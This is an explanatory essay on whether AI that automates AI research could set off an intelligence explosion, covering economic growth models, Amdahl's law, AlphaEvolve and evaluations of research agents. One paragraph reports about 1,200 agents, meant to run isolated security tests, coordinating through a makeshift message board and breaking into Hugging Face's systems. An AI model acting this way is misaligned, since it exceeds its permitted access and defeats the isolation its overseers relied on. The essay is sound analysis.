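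Seventeen participants described much the same progression, in which AI first helps people write programs, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. A scientist at a leading company thought that a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having ideas for it, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can easily produce many ideas. One doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas AI models tend to learn what is typical.

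Participants disagreed more about how easily AI would get that far. Most of those at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, but only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. People at the companies have seen the latest systems first-hand, but their employers have a commercial reason to encourage high expectations. Several academics said their colleagues are sceptical partly out of habit and see talking about an intelligence explosion as a risk to their reputations.

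The agreement among the 17 is only modest evidence for the order. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through recommendations and professional contacts. They tried to include dissenters, but the sample probably still has too many people who already took the idea seriously. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The interviewers asked about the automation of AI research, but not whether it would come before the automation of law or accounting. The answers therefore support the view that coding will be automated before the rest of AI research, but provide little evidence about whether AI research will be automated before other work.

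### General ability first

In Good's argument, general ability comes first, because his ultraintelligent machine already surpasses people at everything when it begins to design its successor. The argument shows that such a machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. It doesn't show that a lesser machine would fail to start one, and Good didn't need that claim. As a prediction about order, the argument fits recent history badly. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, so recursive self-improvement in the wide sense has begun, although no current system surpasses people at everything.

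A weaker version is more plausible. Research taste may depend on a broad understanding of mathematics, hardware, experimental evidence and what people want from AI. If so, an AI might acquire it only by becoming generally capable, and would then match the best AI researchers and the best experts in other fields at about the same time. There would be almost no narrow stage. An AI that could run a whole research programme but remained mediocre at law, medicine and business would be strong evidence against this view.

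### A few deep insights or many small parts?

These predictions reflect an older disagreement about what makes minds capable, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might enable one project's AI to improve itself from modest beginnings until it far surpassed everyone else. He thought this could take weeks or even hours, leaving the rest of the world little time to change first. He pointed to human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar design, yet only humans build rockets. A fairly small biological change seemed to have made an enormous difference to ability.

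Hanson instead attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which let people share discoveries and pass them on. Economic innovation, too, usually consists of many small improvements at many firms, which copy and buy from one another. He expected AI to need a large stock of knowledge and tools that no single project could produce. A project with a clever new idea would still have to trade with the rest of the economy, and its rivals would soon learn from it.

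If general ability requires only a few insights, it can arrive suddenly, without a long period in which partly capable machines spread through the economy. If it instead accumulates from many parts, AI should take over one kind of work after another, and there is no obvious reason for AI research to be the first.

The evidence since 2008 partly supports both sides. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his view, because a fairly simple program had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within days. Hanson replied that success in one narrow game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Language models are a better test. A single training method has improved their translation, programming and mathematics together, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the method also needed a vast amount of human writing, and several companies have reached similar levels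 by using similar hardware and one another's ideas. This fits Hanson's expectations better. A project that pulled years ahead of its rivals because of one discovery would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### Many specialised services first

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, develops a version of the many-parts view called "Comprehensive AI Services". A service is an AI system that performs a limited task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing another AI system. Drexler argued that developers could reach superhuman ability across nearly all fields by adding services, without building a single general agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

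His model starts from the way people already develop AI. They collect data, design a system, train it, test it and put it to use, and they can automate each of these steps separately. As they do, new services become cheaper and faster to build. Eventually, one of the services develops new services on request. Together, the services are then general in the sense that they can produce a system for any task someone brings to them, even though each service remains specialised.

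This is recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, but no individual system has to improve itself, and people can still decide which services to build. Automating AI research is central to Drexler's model, so his order partly agrees with the one Chan and colleagues expect. The two views differ mainly in what AI looks like along the way. Drexler accepted that people could build general agents but thought they would have little need to. He expected that highly capable services would probably come first, so his order is likely but not necessary.

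The main problem for Drexler's model is that a single general system can be cheaper to build than hundreds of specialised ones, because what it learns in one field helps it in others. In competition mathematics, for instance, general-purpose models soon overtook specialised ones. Drexler's predicted order would look much more plausible if specialised systems had stayed ahead and developers had achieved general ability by connecting them.

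His description still fits much of how companies use AI. They often run many copies of a general-purpose model, each with a limited assignment and a set of tools. But agents with limited assignments can still act beyond them. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate security tests and meant them to work in isolation. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

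### The wider economy first

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that AI will transform ordinary work before it takes over research. Both were then at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, and soon left to help found a company that aims to automate work. According to official American statistics, private research accounts for only a small part of the growth in what workers produce per hour, while investment in equipment and other capital accounts for more. Erdil and Barnett concluded that AI's greatest economic value would come from automating labour in general.

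Erdil and Barnett also argued that research takes a wider range of skills than people assume. Medical scientists, for example, have to handle equipment, supervise staff and work with other institutions, as well as reason about evidence. They expect AI to automate many routine jobs before it can do everything a researcher does, though they present this order as likely but not certain.

Their argument is stronger for medicine than for AI, where researchers do nearly all their work on computers. They reply that AI research also depends on experiments, which need scarce computing power, so better reasoning alone would speed it up only to a limited extent. Adoption is a harder problem for them. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. A hospital or a construction firm has to buy the system, test it and reorganise work around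 it, and may need a regulator's approval.

Commercial incentives don't clearly favour either order. Twenty of the people Field and colleagues interviewed gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. One former employee of a leading company reckoned $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would be a strong reason not to rent the AI out. A start-up founder thought companies couldn't afford to hold models back, because they need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

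Kokotajlo expects the reverse of Erdil and Barnett's order. In an interview reported by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he expects companies to automate coding and AI research first. Models that train themselves would then reach superintelligence quickly, and mass unemployment would begin between 2028 and 2030. His order is wrong if AI takes over a large share of ordinary jobs while AI companies still compete to hire researchers, and Erdil and Barnett's is wrong if those companies stop needing human researchers while employment and output elsewhere stay close to their earlier trends.

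Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes both possibilities. On its "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. On its "turbocharged economy" path, AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks and drives growth in many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people, many workers lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error how to deal with AI agents of roughly human ability. The intelligence explosion comes later. By then, a singularity in the sense of accelerating change could be well under way, although AI would not yet have surpassed people in general ability.

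Forethought isn't very convinced by the case for concentrating on the silent path, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing AI already seems close to being able to change a good deal. It leans towards a path in which AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, rather than towards a turbocharged economy. It is more confident that the order matters than it is about what the order will be.

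According to Forethought, people can change the order by investing in some technologies and slowing the adoption of others. For example, they could develop AI that helps institutions coordinate before they automate AI research. To the extent that this is possible, no single order is necessary, and what comes before an intelligence explosion depends partly on choices people have yet to make.

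## Could skill in AI research alone start an intelligence explosion?

Even if AI becomes superhuman at AI research before it does at most other work, that skill might not set off an intelligence explosion, which is what "singularity" means in this section. The strong reading of the ordering claim, that a narrow superhuman AI researcher must bring about the singularity, could be wrong in two ways. That skill might not be enough, because an intelligence explosion might also require abilities that a narrow system lacks. Or the skill might not have to be superhuman, because a very large number of expert-level systems could do the same work.

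### What happens when only part of the work speeds up

AI research involves several kinds of work, and AI doesn't speed them all up equally. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share among themselves. The formula that now bears his name applies to any job with several parts. If a fraction p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

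speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project lasts 100 days. The team spends 40 days writing code, 30 days waiting for experiments to finish, and 30 days on judgement, which includes choosing the experiments and working out what the results mean. An AI that writes code instantly cuts the project to 60 days, making research 1.67 times as fast. After that, better coding can't help. If AI instead makes everything but the waiting ten times faster, 70 days of work shrink to seven and the project takes 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7. Even if everything but the waiting took no time, the speed-up would be only 3.3.

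This calculation assumes that the team still runs the same experiments, but better judgement might make some of them unnecessary. If the AI in the second case also halved the waiting time by choosing better experiments, the project would take 22 days, a speed-up of about 4.5 times.

Nobody knows how far this could go. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, considers two possibilities for a superintelligent AI that works on AI development. It might be only three times as productive as people if each breakthrough first requires a long series of small results, or a thousand times as productive if people regularly miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have. The ceiling of 3.3 in the example applies only if the waiting is unavoidable.

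Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar reasoning to the algorithms used to train AI. In one of their examples, training depends on two processes that each need computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If both need the same amount at the start, even reducing one to zero would only halve the total. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt", unless AI also began to improve the other process.

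A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on AI chips is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less where checking is hard, as with a new model design. An AI that was superhuman only at the easily checked parts of AI research would probably cause a spurt rather than an explosion.

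### Which skills can improve themselves?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, worked out what a skill would need to start an intelligence explosion. He wanted his argument to work even if general intelligence does not exist or cannot be measured, so he replaced intelligence with two capacities, which he called G and H.

G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that when a system has more of it, the system's ability to create systems with G increases at least in proportion. H is another capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and large enough gains in G always bring some gain in H. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, that machine can build one with still more, and H rises along with G. This continues unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision stops it.

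This argument does not require G to be general. Chalmers suggested programming ability as a possible G and a specific reasoning ability as H. Like Yudkowsky, he accepted that the process could in principle start with a machine that is below human level overall.

Programming is a doubtful choice for G because of Amdahl's law. In the invented project, coding ten times as fast makes the research only about 1.6 times as fast, so the ability to build better programmers doesn't rise in proportion to programming ability. Skill in AI research as a whole is a better candidate because it includes the judgement that limits progress once coding is fast.

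Even that skill might not amplify itself. Chalmers considered gains that shrink like those in Yudkowsky's weaker chain reaction. If the first gain were 10% and each later one were half the last, the total improvement would be only about 21%. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of a rapid explosion, including Chalmers, haven't adequately supported their assumptions about growth. This is a fair criticism of the argument as a prediction. The argument shows that a narrow skill would be enough if it amplified itself, but only measurements can show whether skill in AI research does.

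The link between G and H also needs evidence. Chalmers thought it more plausible that a self-amplifying skill would bring gains in science than in happiness. But the link can be indirect, because the first system doesn't need H if it can create another system that has it. An AI that is skilled at AI research but has no talent for medicine could still design a successor that surpasses every doctor. A narrow system could therefore lead to general superintelligence without becoming general itself.

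### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues build an economic model around a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which affect what the economy produces. They ask when progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers, training compute or other outside resources. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for an intelligence explosion from software alone.

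The condition involves several elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The efficiency of AI algorithms keeps accelerating if:

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of further improvement, b is the effect of efficiency on narrow capability, and c is the effect of narrow capability on the pace of improvement. The direct effect can be positive because old discoveries help with new ones, or negative because the easy discoveries have already been made.

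Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.7. The total is 1.1, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 1.1%. The pace grows faster than efficiency, so progress accelerates. The condition doesn't include broad capability, so on this model narrow skill is enough to make AI algorithms improve faster and faster.

Skill in AI research that accelerates progress in algorithms won't necessarily accelerate AI's other capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithms must keep carrying over to them. Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens that link by 0.2%. The total that determines whether broad capabilities accelerate then falls from 1.1 to 0.9, which is below the threshold. Algorithms would improve at an accelerating rate while the growth of broad capabilities slowed.

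Skill in AI research alone could start an intelligence explosion if AI surpassed people at improving algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them in other practical fields. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect rapid progress in areas where computers can easily check results, such as software, games and mathematics, while messier fields progress more slowly. They acknowledge that dividing abilities cleanly into two groups is a strong simplification, since advances in mathematics and coding would also affect the economy.

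A narrow acceleration therefore counts as an intelligence explosion if people measure AI progress by the efficiency of algorithms and the pace rises enough to fit years of advances into months, but not if they measure progress by ability across most intellectual work.

Ord shows how much two such measures can differ. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9%, it fails about once in 1,000, and at 100% it never fails, so the average time between failures is infinite. A graph of that time would contain a mathematical singularity, although the system had only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord also doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current models excel at tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate an answer. He mainly means this as a warning about measurements, and doesn't predict that any useful ability will become infinite.

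Narrow progress could quickly become broad if an AI trying to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Cunningham and colleagues give this example, but they also suspect that AI systems doing research might be good at making measurable improvements and much worse at finding major breakthroughs of this kind. If so, a narrow system would be especially unlikely to make the discovery it needed to become general.

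### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is a good example of AI that excels at an easily checked part of AI research. It combines language models with a process modelled on evolution. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person first supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Language models then propose changes to earlier programs. The system runs and scores the new versions, adds the best working ones to its collection and repeats the cycle. It keeps some variety in the collection so that it doesn't get stuck on a single approach.

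Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a small matrix multiplication program used to train its Gemini models. It reported that the program became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This kind of tuning had taken engineers months, but AlphaEvolve needed days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

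Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this was recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, but the gain was small. A 1% saving shortens a three-month training run by about a day. By Amdahl's law, if running a program 1.23 times as fast cuts the total by 1%, the program must originally have taken up roughly 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only that 5%. Larger gains have to come from other parts of training, and it would take almost 70 successive savings of 1% to halve the total time.

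People also did some of the hardest work before AlphaEvolve started. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts who used the system spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. A program can optimise a score only after someone has decided what to score. That decision is fairly easy when the goal is faster matrix multiplication, but it may be most of the problem when the goal is a new research direction.

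### Two tests of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research avoid this difficulty by giving the AI a fixed target, such as training a small model as fast as possible. AI systems have beaten human results on several such tests. Other projects have submitted papers written by AI to ordinary peer review. One system, AI Scientist-v2, produced three papers for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But peer review is a noisy measure. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

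Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from a good paper that had not yet been published, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

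They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and a computer with full internet access.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence. The papers did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4.

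The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with time to spare and more than half of the model credit unspent. They also had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and none recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

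These agents could do the coding but not the judgement. In the invented project, even instant coding makes research only 1.67 times as fast in that case. The result also weakens the idea that research judgement simply comes with broad competence, because Claude Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose model and still wasn't a good researcher.

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded on half of all such projects would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The setup around the model could also have limited its performance, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both made by OpenAI. Nearly all the same failures appeared, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools was at fault but doesn't show how later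 models would do. The tests also measured whether an agent could finish a project alone, and it might do much better if a researcher corrected it every few hours.

### Many experts instead of one genius

An AI with research judgement only as good as a top human researcher's might still start an intelligence explosion, because a company could run an enormous number of copies of it. Educating a human expert takes decades, whereas a company that already has an expert-level AI needs only more computing power to run another copy.

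Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies of an AI researcher today's hardware could run. AI models process and produce text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion of them a day. In tests of AI research that lasted up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average, a rough figure for one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

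The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power as today's models. If it had to think ten times as long about each problem, OpenAI could run only a tenth as many copies. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to AI researchers, leaving none for customers. Even so, 1% of that capacity would be enough for 200,000 AI researchers on the central estimate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, software efficiency gains at even the current pace would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years.

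A workforce a thousand times as large wouldn't make progress a thousand times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems can't be solved until others are. In a standard model Ord describes, research output is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1 and smaller the more they get in each other's way. With a thousand times as many researchers, output rises a thousandfold if λ is 1, about 32-fold if it is one half, and less than sixfold if it is one quarter.

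Copies of one model might duplicate work even more than people do, because they share the same training and tend to have the same ideas. If the model gives up on ambitious ideas too early, as in the shadow evaluations, a million copies could all make that mistake. But AI teams could have advantages in coordination. Second Thoughts points out that a human team often has to wait for the one person who knows a particular part of the project, whereas an AI team could copy that member. Developers might also find ways for AI systems to share memories directly.

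Computing power is a harder problem. The copies need chips to run on, and the company can't use those chips for experiments at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 2 million without adding hardware for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for them. Second Thoughts argues that a million Einsteins would likewise spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

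Chan and colleagues defend the idea of a large effect by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is plausible, but a bottleneck limits speedups more than slowdowns. In the invented project, doing the coding and judgement ten times more slowly would stretch 100 days to 730, while doing them ten times faster would shorten the project only to 37. Losing most researchers could therefore slow progress greatly even if adding many more sped it up only modestly.

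A large workforce could get around some of this by relying on small experiments, checking designs more carefully before running them, and running each experiment more efficiently. It is uncertain how well these methods would work, because an idea that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one. More workers also can't always make up for a lack of talent. Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. This objection is weaker for copies of a top researcher than for copies of an average one, but it would matter if the next advance needed an insight beyond any human expert.

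The argument from copies therefore shows that superhuman skill isn't obviously necessary to start an explosion, though it doesn't show that expert-level AI would definitely start one. Ord calls the process in these models a "labour explosion", because the amount of research labour grows, not the intelligence of each worker. He adds that the AI workforce could use its time to develop more intelligent systems. A superhuman AI researcher could then be a product of the explosion rather than its cause. That would refute the strong reading's claim that a narrow superhuman researcher is required, even if building one remained a likely way to start an explosion.

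A defender of the strong reading could reply that millions of copies working together form a single system, which might far exceed any human research team and so already be superhuman at AI research. This reply saves the claim that superhuman research must come first, but mostly by applying "superhuman" to the group instead of to each copy. It also doesn't show that the system must be narrow. If each copy also matched the top experts in law, medicine and business, the group could start an explosion without any narrow stage.

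## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it fade?

A company with millions of AI researchers would probably make faster progress at first, but its pace might not keep rising. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists have a standard model of how these two effects combine, and several groups have tried to measure them. "Singularity" still means an intelligence explosion here, except in the phrase "mathematical singularity".

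### The standard model

The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research adds to a stock of ideas. Ord writes its central equation like this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, or how much work the software does with a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is lower when researchers get in each other's way more, and the exponent β (beta) is higher when good ideas run out faster. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by about 30% every time A doubles.

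While people do the research, a company can offset this only by hiring more of them. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows with A. Suppose the company runs its AI researchers on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many:

L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

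Since δ and C stay the same, this is Ord's equation dA/dt = k × A^p again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p exceeds 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

If r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

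Dividing the equation by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and a tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.1, an increase of 26%. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.83, and the same rise in A reduces the growth rate by 21%.

Papers define r differently. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the first case rather than 1.2. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere.

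### Acceleration and explosion are different things

When r is above 1, progress speeds up, but it can do so very slowly. In the first case, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, progress becomes ten times as fast only after more than 13 years, by which time A has grown ten-billionfold. The curve reaches infinity, a mathematical singularity, a year and a half later, yet for the first decade nobody would call the process an intelligence explosion. Software would probably hit some limit long before it was ten billion times as efficient.

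If r is below 1, the loop fades even when AI helps to improve AI. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes this point against people who think a runaway is more or less inevitable once AI approaches human ability.

But a fading loop can deliver a lot of progress quickly if automation brings a large jump at the start. Suppose efficiency doubles every year before automation, the new AI workforce immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and r is then 0.83. The pace falls by 21% with every tenfold rise in A, so after a thousandfold rise it is still five times what it was before automation. Ten doublings would take about 17 months instead of ten years. This would be an intelligence explosion as defined here, because it packs years of progress into months, even though the pace would be falling throughout.

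In Ord's simpler example, AI makes research ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant. Society would still have to cope with a decade's worth of progress every year. Chan and colleagues' requirement that the acceleration sustain itself is therefore too strict if the initial jump is large enough. Whether automation could bring a jump of that size depends mainly on research bottlenecks, especially the computing power available for experiments.

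### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged those results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, then calculated how fast progress would accelerate after full automation.

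With those values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, but only if r stayed at its starting value while efficiency improved roughly 370-fold.

The estimates are too uncertain to show that this would happen. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1, so the data for the other two are compatible with either acceleration or fading.

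The average λ is also suspiciously high, since it exceeds the model's maximum of 1. This is probably because computing power grew quickly over the same period. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Attributing gains to researchers alone when those gains also needed more chips would make r look too high. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would reduce r to 0.99, although a proper new estimate would probably change β as well.

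Chan and colleagues list other problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a subfield, which distorts r if important contributors worked in neighbouring fields that grew at a different rate. Most estimates also measure how efficiently a company can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the company can run one. Finally, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, so r could be higher than they suggest.

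According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas built their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. These findings make an explosion less likely but don't rule one out, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, while progress fades only if β is also greater than λ.

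A λ estimated from people may also not apply to AI agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems sooner but does much less to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop. Studies that predict an explosion assume far larger gains. If research progress depends on solving hard problems, λ could be much lower for AI than for people, and r would fall with it. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data so far and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

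### Bottlenecks the model leaves out

The standard model includes researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A company with a fixed number of chips could then run fewer and fewer meaningful experiments as its models grew. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this on their own, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

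Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers already use very small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and AI might help them do so more accurately. Whitfill and Wu also used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily the first can substitute for the second, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

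The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone adds almost nothing, a larger AI workforce won't add much either.

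Better algorithms might also be useful only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Any further rise in A adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Past progress has favoured large training runs, but perhaps only because companies expected to have more computing power every year and looked for algorithms that would use it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

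Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answer. Much of AI research qualifies, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it works better. In biology, getting the answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

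Some of these limits loosen if C isn't fixed. A company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips and data, which help it make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra feedback can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so on its own. But it is slower, because companies have to raise money, order chips and build data centres.

### How strong is the loop now?

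Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked how close today's mix of people and AI is to an acceleration that would continue without more researchers or computing power.

They first compared research effort with results, taking both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, which puts the returns to research effort at 1. They then measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which means raising research productivity by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at Anthropic 15% more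 productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

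Naam uses the same model but says the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, probably because he assumes AI helps less. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

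The gap grows further if AI speeds up people's work but not the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only 59% (the cube root of four is about 1.59), and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. If people became only twice as productive, it would have to be slightly more than ten times stronger. Naam's range is therefore reasonable, and the 1.7 depends on accepting the staff's estimate and applying it to all research.

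Some of the other inputs could be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues took their figure for algorithmic progress, a threefold rise in efficiency each year, from a study of the first stage of training. Another study they cite covered the whole process and estimated a tenfold rise. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

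An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent figure would be about 17%, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The most direct sign of a speed-up would be faster progress at the AI companies themselves, such as the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. Woodhouse says in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that a doubled pace would largely meet Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement, but that definition requires a closed loop. METR's report does suggest that the loop has strengthened. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth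 in training compute didn't cause the acceleration of late 2025. But a doubled pace could still level off. The pace would have to keep rising with the same staff and computing power to show that the loop sustains itself, and AI companies keep adding both.

### How long each round takes

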